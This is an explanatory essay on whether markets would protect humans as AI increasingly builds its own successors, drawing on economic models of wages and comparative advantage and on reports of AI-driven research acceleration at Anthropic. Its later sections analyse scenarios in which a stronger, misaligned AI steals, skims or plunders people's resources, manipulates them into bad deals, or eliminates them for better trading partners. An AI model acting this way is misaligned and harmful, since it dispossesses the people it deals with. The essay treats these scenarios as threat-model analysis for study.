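# Would markets reward keeping humans alongside self-improving AI?

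## The question and the terms it needs

Self-improving AI is AI that does a growing share of the work of building its own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up the development of the next. Such systems could eventually do most of the work in an economy, and people would then need some reason to expect decent treatment. One proposed reason is commercial. Paying people, trading with them or at least leaving them alone might be more profitable than the alternatives, and companies might earn more by building AI that looks after human interests. This proposal combines two questions, and an example of each helps to show the difference.

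Suppose an AI runs an entire mining firm, and good ore lies under a town of 2,000 people. The firm can hire the townspeople, spare them by digging somewhere else, or push them off the land. In this invented example, digging under the town would bring in $50 million a year after costs, and the next-best site would bring in $30 million. Sparing the town therefore costs the firm $20 million a year. Economists call this an opportunity cost, meaning what a resource would have produced in its best other use. If the residents' work adds $8 million a year to profits after wages, the firm would still make $12 million more a year by digging under the town. It would have reason to leave the residents where they are only if something else outweighed that gain, such as a title deed that courts enforce or the residents' ability to stop the trucks.

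Now take a decision that people make today. A company has finished training a powerful model and isn't sure it is safe. Suppose three more months of testing would cost $300 million in lost profit and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society as a whole (0.1% of a trillion), which is more than the delay costs. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so the same reduction is worth at most $50 million to its shareholders, and they do better by at least $250 million if the company releases the model immediately. The rest of the benefit, at least $950 million, is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

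The mining case is about whether an economy run largely by AI would still gain from having humans in it. The release case is about whether customers, investors, courts and rivals give today's companies reasons to build AI that preserves human interests. Companies might face good incentives now and still build an economy with no use for people, so the two questions can have different answers.

Both cases depend on alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals match the interests of the people it affects. A well-aligned mining AI would spare the town even at a loss. Incentives matter to the extent that alignment falls short, and they can be effective. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that human society relies on them constantly, since even people with very bad motives mostly behave tolerably when misbehaving isn't in their interest. An AI could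 therefore behave acceptably even if its goals differed somewhat from human values. Grace adds that the goals of more capable creatures probably need to be closer to human values for them to be safe. That concession is a problem here, because a self-improving AI's successors keep getting more capable.

### What it means for a market to want people

A market is a large number of exchanges in which goods go to whoever wants them and can pay for them. A hungry person without money adds nothing to the demand for bread. Since a market has no wishes of its own, "the market wants humans" has to be shorthand for something more definite, and it has four possible meanings.

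People may be useful workers, so that a firm loses output by doing without them. Whether this could hold even where AI is better at every task depends on comparative advantage, which a producer has when it gives up less of other goods than anyone else to make something. People may also be paying customers, but only if they get money from wages, property or transfers. If the mining town loses its jobs and has no assets, the firm loses nothing when the town stops buying from it.

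People may also own land, shares or the AI systems themselves. Grace thinks it plausible that AI systems somewhat above human level will draw no wages, since they presumably won't need them to work, and that human owners will receive the proceeds. People could then be rich without being useful, for as long as their ownership rights hold. Finally, people may be able to impose costs. They can strike, sue, vote for a tax, cut off electricity or wreck machinery.

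Money can also reach people because someone cares about them. Pets have no money, but their owners buy them food out of affection. That affection protects the pet, and the market only delivers the food. Similarly, an AI that paid for human welfare out of concern for humans would be aligned, and its good treatment of people would not be evidence that markets protect them.

People in the same four roles can put pressure on the companies that build AI. Engineers can quit, customers can go elsewhere, shareholders can sell, and courts and regulators can impose fines. Grace gives two reasons why buyers should pay less for AI that they can't trust. A slightly misaligned system does the job less well, and a system whose alignment nobody can verify is a risky purchase even if it is in fact aligned. She acknowledges that buyers weigh the side effects that affect them, but some affect other people,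 so she expects companies to build systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly than would be best for society.

Companies may all want more caution and still not get it. Suppose two companies would both prefer three more months of testing, but each expects to lose its customers if it waits alone, so both release without the extra testing. This is a coordination failure, in which parties acting separately reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a similar argument about itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company held in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and it called for a verifiable mechanism covering several laboratories in several countries.

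### How far self-improvement has gone

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, one of the few "frontier" companies that train the most capable models. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large chunks under close direction, and none of the work reached AL5.

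Claude also did the grading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Any bias in that procedure would probably have inflated the February figure too, so the increase since February is more reliable than the latest figure itself.

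How long any human advantage lasts depends on the speed of AI progress, which a share of tasks does not measure. The best outside estimate of that speed appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this result. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

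The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the tasks behind it have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of runaway self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much". That complaint seems fair, though the missing evidence could point either way.

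Anthropic's safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version of that report, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a model). On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold.

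Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive filings and found that Anthropic based the determination in that announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Under the policy, a model would also reach the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff, including engineers, at a price competitive with the cost of employing them. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. This second test is more relevant to whether people remain useful workers, because it compares the price of the AI with the cost of employing people.

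Doubling the pace of progress still implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but neither worked on the study nor saw the unredacted report. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. For total growth to double, the algorithms' rate must triple if they used to supply half of the total, or rise to 2.5 times its old level if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

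Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally, which in the standard economic formula gives

research speed = (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½.

If experiment compute stays on its previous path, doubling research speed takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra raises the 9 to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from the best internal model at about 12 times.

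The match is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the exponent of one half was chosen for convenience. If the exponent for labour were one third, the same range of 2 to 3 would require 8 to 27 times the labour.

People disagree most about whether the process will now reinforce itself. METR saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months, though it warned that it might have missed some. It also judged that AI can't yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. That date is early even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most of whom, according to Mother Jones, think those risks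 are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Why the pace matters

So far, automation at Anthropic has gone together with more jobs there. Citing the listing documents, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, while headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. One would expect this while people still do a step that AI can't. At Anthropic, human code review is now the bottleneck. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI cuts the rest to nothing, the project runs only ten times faster. Reviewers' time is very valuable because the whole project has to wait for them.

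That value lasts only as long as humans do the step. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in its June paper. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, the gains continue while people keep control of direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which even the reviewers and directors are no longer necessary. Human usefulness could therefore be real, and even rise, but still be temporary. In the third future, the value of the residents' work in the mining town would fall from $8 million toward zero, but the firm would still give up $20 million by sparing them.

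If that happens, much will depend on which AI systems are then running things, and companies are choosing the character of those systems now, while people are still their employees, customers, shareholders and regulators. Those companies already face conflicting incentives. Anthropic told prospective investors that using each Claude to help build the next keeps accelerating its development and is "further strengthening our leadership position". In the same filing, it acknowledged that the practice could pose a considerable safety risk. When METR's assessment came out with most of its best evidence redacted, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended the redactions for two reasons, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that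 publishing them would show other developers how to go faster.

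## Would an AI economy still pay for human work?

A firm can profit from hiring someone who is worse than its machines at every task, because of comparative advantage. An invented economy with two products, designs and units of care, shows how this works. In this example, a compute-hour is an hour's use of a fixed block of computing hardware running AI.

| One hour of | Designs, if it makes only designs | Care, if it makes only care | Designs given up per unit of care |
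|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human work | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 units of care in the time a person can produce 1 design or 5 units of care. The AI is 100 times as productive at design and 10 times as productive at care. But compute used for care can't be used for design, so the AI gives up 2 designs for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only 0.2. She therefore has a comparative advantage in care, and both sides gain if she trades each unit of care for between 0.2 and 2 designs.

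Take a price of 1 design. The person spends her hour on care, sells the 5 units and receives 5 designs, where she could have made only 1 herself. The AI's operator pays 5 designs for care that would have cost it 10. She is 4 designs better off and the operator is 5 better off. The 9 extra designs exist because a tenth of a compute-hour has moved from care to design, which adds 10, while the person has stopped making her 1. The size of the AI's lead doesn't matter. If a compute-hour made a million designs or 500,000 units of care, care would still cost the AI 2 designs and the same bargain would be open. (All of this supposes that the stronger party trades for what it wants and doesn't simply take it.)

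### The ceiling on the wage

Gains from trade do not guarantee that the person can live on her share. No employer will pay more for an hour of her care than the price of the compute that would do the same work. Her 5 units would take 5/50 = 0.1 compute-hours, so

highest hourly wage = (human output per hour ÷ AI output per compute-hour) × price of a compute-hour.

Suppose a worker does 1/10 as much care work in an hour as an AI does in a compute-hour, and 1/100 as much design work. The price of compute limits her pay. She can earn at most $10 an hour in care if a compute-hour costs $100, and at most $0.10 if it costs $1. Care is her best job at both prices because she has a comparative advantage in it.

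Suppose a day's food costs $5 and she works eight hours a day. She can earn up to $80 a day with compute at $100 but only up to 80 cents with compute at $1, and she can no longer afford food once the price of compute drops below $6.25. Trade still benefits both sides below that price. If she charged 7.5 cents an hour with compute at $1, the operator would save 2.5 cents an hour and she would earn more than seven times what she could from designing, but her 60 cents a day wouldn't cover her food. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that no law of economics ensures that jobs will pay above any particular threshold.

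Cheaper compute lowers her wage only relative to some goods. With compute at $100, a design costs $1 to make, and her hourly pay of $10 buys ten. If compute falls to $1, her pay falls to 10 cents, but a design costs a cent, so she can still buy ten. She also doesn't lose if the AI becomes twice as good at both tasks, because her hour then replaces half as much compute but each compute-hour makes twice as many designs. She loses if the AI catches up in care alone. If it could produce 500 units of care per compute-hour, each unit would cost it 0.2 designs, the same as it costs her, and there would be no gains from trade.

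Cheaper compute is harmless if it makes food cheaper at the same rate. The danger comes from goods that need land, energy or water, especially if AI uses those resources too.

### Could scarce compute keep people in good jobs?

The best-known argument that an AI economy could still pay for human work comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) borrows a textbook case in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his hours are limited and better spent on deals. AI is similarly limited by compute, which is finite at any moment and which human workers don't use. Smith accepts that AI may surpass people at every task, but he still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

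In his main example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the hour. The AI would produce five times as much value as the doctor, but $1,000 less than it would in engineering, so the doctor handles the appointment.

Those figures can't last, though. While engineering pays twice as much as medicine, operators will keep adding compute to engineering, and each new project will be worth less than the one before. Once the next project is worth only $1,000, operators will also use the AI for medical appointments. The human doctor's hour replaces a fifth of a unit of compute, so it will then be worth at most $200. If the best remaining use of a unit of compute were worth $10, the doctor's hour would be worth at most $2.

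Smith anticipates this reply and argues that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society demands more of what AI does best, which raises the cost of using AI for anything else. He is right that comparative advantage would survive, but the wage depends on the value of one more unit of compute, which can fall even as the total value of compute rises sharply. Steve Newman objects more broadly in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions, which fail in a world with strong AI.

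Smith himself raises the most serious exception, which is competition for energy. People need energy even though they don't need compute. If making more compute takes only more energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until most people can't afford fuel or even food. He points to a similar result in the market for water, where agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's supply and sometimes leaves households in the area short. He doubts that energy will be the only constraint, because chip factories are also very hard to build (by a rule of thumb called Rock's law, their cost doubles every four years). He also expects most governments to intervene if lives are at stake.

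When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he clarified that good jobs are assured provided that some constraint limits AI without limiting people. He now favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that humans need. This position is reasonable, but it relies on legislation for much of the protection.

### What happens to wages when machines can do everything?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build a formal economic model of the whole path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks, and at any task they can do, a unit of capital (in effect, machines) produces exactly as much as a unit of labour. The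 tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back output even if the others are plentiful.

Automation raises wages at first, because the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, as code review has at Anthropic. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Labour earns more than capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this holds until Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond that, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everybody, so some people work on the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Most of the fall in wages comes before that point. In one example with this ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall when that share reaches around 83%, and they drop by about 85%. Workers would see their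 pay rise for most of the transition and could easily mistake that for evidence that their wages were safe.

New capital makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up, so they depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, when the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The published parameters imply that wages fall by nearly two thirds, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.50 at the end, while the economy keeps growing at 18% a year. But in a simulation where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital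 has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Fixed resources make the outlook worse. Korinek and Suh add an input such as minerals that nobody can produce more of, and give it a tenth of total income. Even with automation at the slow pace of 1% a year, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. The fixed supply holds back investment, so capital can't keep up with automation, however long the tail of tasks that only humans can do. The wage ends up equal to the lowest return at which investors will still maintain the capital stock, which is 0.14 with the same parameters. Smith worried that AI would outbid people for energy, but in this version wages fall even without any outbidding.

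Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the wage ceiling with a more general argument. He assumes that some finite amount of compute will eventually be able to do each kind of work, and that the world's compute will grow without bound. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

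This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which might suggest that people should specialise in some bottlenecks and AI in others. Restrepo's explanation is that the AI side of the economy becomes too large for that. If only humans provided care, and care were a bottleneck, designs would multiply while the amount of care stayed the same. Eventually it would pay to put compute into care too, and from then on the AI's cost would set the price of care. If all work is bottleneck work,

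output = A × (total compute + compute needed to replace all human workers),

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Each worker earns A times the compute that would replace her, which in the care example is 0.1 compute-hours. Workers in supplementary jobs that remain human earn less than the corresponding amount, since otherwise someone would automate the jobs.

A settles at a constant above zero. That supports Smith's claim that AI always has an opportunity cost, but not his claim that the cost rises without limit. Wages stop growing while output keeps rising with compute, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers combined can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, existing hardware matches 1,000 to 100,000 brains and would have to double roughly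 16 to 23 times to match 8 billion. Compute is therefore still very scarce if AI needs as much of it as a brain does, but less scarce if AI can do the same jobs with less.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that pay adjusts gradually if the limit is compute, but if the limit is algorithms, a worker's pay drops abruptly once software can do the last task that required her skill. The second case seems more likely with self-improving AI, because better algorithms are one of the main things it would produce.

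Restrepo also finds, more hopefully, that total wages after AGI can't be lower than they were before it. If they were, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn the old wages. The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need farmland and electricity, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AI would ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise, though people who own no land might not benefit.

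Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. Korinek and Suh start from today's economy, where workers earn more than they would without machines because machines make their scarce labour more valuable. Full automation removes that premium, and the wage falls to 0.50, which is what their workers would earn if machines could do nothing.

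Faster invention could offset part of the loss. Korinek and Suh find that automating research raises the returns to both labour and capital. Restrepo's equations imply the same, since new knowledge multiplies the output of both people and compute. People could then become richer even as their share of income shrank towards zero.

### Full employment at lower pay

AI may also lower wages without anyone losing a job. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theory paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help larger teams function. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill, so the weaker skill counts for more. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers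 of coders and writers averages 5 at both, so its competence is 5. Human teams can therefore outperform an AI that is better than the average person working alone.

The example then adds an AI that matches the average individual in competence and coordination and costs 1 per copy to run. All fourteen people stay employed, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because AI firms increase supply, which lowers the price of what everyone sells. When the AI becomes better than every human at both coding and writing, specialists earn 0.39, less than a tenth of their original wage, and coordinators earn 0.48.

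People in the example accept such wages because they would get only 0.25 if they didn't work. When Imas and colleagues raise that amount to 1 and gradually improve the AI's ability to coordinate, human-only firms disappear at a certain threshold and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero. Full employment therefore depends partly on how little people get without a job, and a job that pays 0.39 is little help to someone who needs 1 to live on. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. In their superintelligence scenario, the specialists still have work but the coordinators don't, and the paper doesn't cover what happens if the AI improves further.

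### A model in which trade stops

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that very capable AI agents and less capable humans end up buying nothing from each other, a result that comparative advantage seems to rule out. In their model, money circulates among agents, and each agent chooses what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction to spend on other agents' products to maximize its long-run utility, or satisfaction, per period.

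In the two-agent case, suppose that B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money and gets a utility of *a* from each dollar. If A buys only from B, the money passes back and forth, and A holds half of it on average, with a utility of *b* per dollar. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if *b*/2 is at least as large as *a*, which means B's products must be at least twice as good as A's own.

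The superintelligence result involves two powerful AI agents and two humans. Every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI than from either human, so the AIs never buy from the humans. Any money a human spent on an AI would therefore never return to the humans, so the humans don't buy from the AIs either.

The assumption that utility per dollar is fixed removes the gains from trade. In the economy with designs and care, care costs the AI $2 a unit when compute is at $100, so a person can win the order by charging $1.50, but nobody in the model can cut a price. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of product, so people have no equivalent of care to be relatively good at. Cai and colleagues leave different products to future work, so the paper doesn't show that superintelligence would be useless to people in an ordinary market.

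The cost of food can keep people from cutting their prices far enough to compete with AI. A care worker who needs $5 a day and produces 40 units of care has to charge at least 12.5 cents a unit. With compute at $1, the AI's cost is 2 cents a unit. AI then offers more per dollar for everything, and its operators have no reason to buy from her. As in the model, people could still trade with one another if they had kept enough land and energy.

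### Are people in the position of horses?

A version of this happened to horses in the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, and pulling was still their comparative advantage. But an hour of a horse's work was worth only the fraction of a truck-hour or tractor-hour that it replaced, and for most horses this fell below the cost of keeping them. Smith points out that calories became cheaper over the period, so feed wasn't the problem. The scarce resources were urban land for stables and human time to care for the animals, and both had more profitable uses.

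The population figures overstate the parallel because owners bred horses to meet the demand for their work, and human populations don't change that way. The parallel does hold for the loss of income. People now keep horses largely for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes, and this supports far fewer horses than haulage did.

Unlike horses, people can also own land or shares, and those who do don't depend on their wages. This is probably the most important difference, but it doesn't help people who own nothing.

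A second difference is that people keep finding new things to do. Nobody worked in "digital media marketing" in 1950, and after decades of automation the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, adjusted for inflation. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Once machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. New tasks have protected workers so far because every wave of automation left some abilities that only humans had.

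Customers may also want a human even when a machine would do the job better. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo is more sceptical. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, never tired and knew the patient perfectly. In his model, enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, so even this work has a wage ceiling, though possibly a high one. The disagreement is about what customers are buying. A machine can compete to make them feel better, but if they want another person's attention, no amount of compute can replace it and the wage ceiling doesn't apply.

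Even if people prefer human service, someone has to be able to pay for it. Smith imagines an economy so rich that customers readily pay $300 for a haircut. But if barbers and therapists only sell to each other, they can't buy food or electricity from the part of the economy that AI runs. They need customers who get income from that part, and these would mostly be people who own capital. Workers without property would depend on those owners staying rich and continuing to prefer human company.

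## When would a stronger AI trade with people instead of taking from them?

The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. In David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine, but either country could refuse and make both goods itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory promises mutual benefit only if each side can refuse, that is, if each side owns itself. In its example, if the dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have the Portuguese do the work they are relatively best at, because that raises total output, but how much they kept would depend on his preferences. Horses were in a similar position, since they never agreed to haul goods and their owners decided when to stop feeding them.

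Stuart Armstrong's post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which an AI gains from trading with a person but would gain more by taking her energy. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If she makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she gets two hamburgers for the energy she would have needed to make one, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video instead of 20. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules she used, it could make 500 videos.

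The AI saves 10 joules by trading with her and gains 10,000 by taking her energy, which is 1,000 times as much. If it lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would try to take her energy at any chance of success above 1 in 1,000. (Armstrong gives 1 in 50,000 for someone who makes a hundred videos, which would be right if the AI lost only the value of a single video by failing.) He concludes that an AI will trade if people already have guarantees against theft, but that the gains from trade don't provide those guarantees.

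Armstrong offers several reasons why countries don't usually take from each other this way. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by such a margin. Most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Governments would also struggle to persuade their own citizens to take part in an invasion. An AI that could replace both the workers and the infrastructure would have much less reason to refrain from taking.

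The mining town has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the firm would make $12 million more a year by evicting the residents than by employing them. Yudkowsky says in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on. Native Americans lost most of that land even though colonists traded with them extensively, especially for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal currency.

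### Ants, dogs and better trading partners

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants have plenty to sell. A colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day, and she guesses that it would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States. Ants could also earn something by leaving a house before the owner buys poison. She thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want and ants probably couldn't keep a bargain. Humans and AI can talk to each other, so this obstacle would disappear.

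Commenters replied that communication isn't enough for trade. People communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but they own the dogs and breed them for obedience, and when a dog stars in a film, its trainer keeps the fee and gives it a biscuit. Another commenter listed four conditions for trade with ants, and expected the last to fail for humans dealing with a superintelligence: easy communication, ants that keep bargains, tasks they can do reliably, and no technology that does those tasks with fewer resources. Grace partly concedes the point, since ants can do many things that people can't, but people may at some stage lose that kind of advantage over AI.

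An AI might also prefer trading partners other than humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that the gains-from-trade argument assumes an AI lacks the will or opportunity to eliminate humans and create a better partner to trade with. They compare this to people clearing a forest to build homes.

The care worker in the earlier example eats $5 of food a day and produces 40 units of care. Suppose the land and energy used to produce her food could run $5 worth of compute instead. At $100 an hour, that compute would produce 2.5 units of care, so feeding her is by far the better use. At $1 an hour, it would produce 250. The two uses are equal at $6.25 an hour, and below that price she can't earn enough to eat. An AI that could take her food would therefore begin to gain from doing so just as she became unable to earn it. If she owned more land than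 she needed to feed herself, the AI would gain from taking the rest even sooner.

A stronger AI wouldn't always need force to take what people own. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a much smarter AI could sell people addictive products or talk them into a series of bad deals. People could end up with almost nothing even if every deal respected their property rights.

### A misaligned AI that wants zinc

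The economist Henry Thompson accepts that an AI might be misaligned, greedy and far stronger than people, but doubts that it would take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works through four games in which people have fewer and fewer defences. The AI in these games gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc. When the paper first circulated in 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed it as a serious model and a contribution to a literature, but did not treat it as the final word.

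In the first game, people can still punish the AI. The AI chooses to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people choose whether to respond. They might fine it, cap its electricity or compute, or cut off its internet access. An AI with legal rights and property of its own would have more to lose. Suppose a theft costs people 50, while recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 30. They will respond, and since the AI expects this, it buys the zinc. If responding would cost them 70, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

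The AI can also get away with any theft that harms people less than responding to it would. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. The comparison is less reassuring if the thefts add up. Ten thefts that each do 20 worth of damage would do 200 in total, and because the game has only one round, people in it have no reason to punish the first theft to prevent the other nine.

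### Rivals to flee to

Thompson next assumes that the AI is too strong to punish. In a single encounter, it would steal. But suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between territories. Thompson takes this idea from Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that local governments have to compete for residents who can move. If the local AI takes everything, people will move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI may therefore do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that they stay.

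The AI never pays for zinc in this game, because it always gains more by skimming than by buying. Competition only makes the AI steal less. Competition also protects people's skills better than their farmland or ore, because they can take their skills to another territory.

A rival AI also has to offer people better terms. Thompson suggests that it might do so because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but he recognises that the AIs might collude. The AIs also have to want what people produce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which treats an AI's independence from people as a variable, finds that competition between AIs can give humans the whole value of their cooperation, but that this value goes to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, however many AIs there are.

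### A monopolist that taxes

In the third game, people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws here on Mancur Olson's work on dictatorship. A ruler who expects to stay in power has what Olson called an encompassing interest in his subjects' output, because he will take a share of it for years. If he takes everything now, they have less reason to produce next year. Thompson's AI can therefore choose to tax people, leaving them enough zinc that they keep producing.

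The choice depends on patience. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything once, T what it takes each year if it restrains itself, and s what it takes each year after it has taken everything. Its discount factor δ is the value to it now of one unit that arrives a year from now. δ is below 1, and it is closer to 1 for a more patient AI. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

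δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

As an illustration, if S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, an AI that taxes instead of plundering gets 60 less in the first year and 30 more in every later year. The threshold discount factor is 60/90, or about 0.67, so the AI will tax as long as it discounts the future by no more than 50% a year. Most human investors are far more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190.

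If machines can do some of the work that people would have done, plunder reduces the AI's later income by less, so s rises.

| Yearly take after plunder (s) | Yearly gain from restraint (T − s) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes | Highest discount rate at which it taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 25 | 15 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 38 | 2 | 0.97 | 3.3% |
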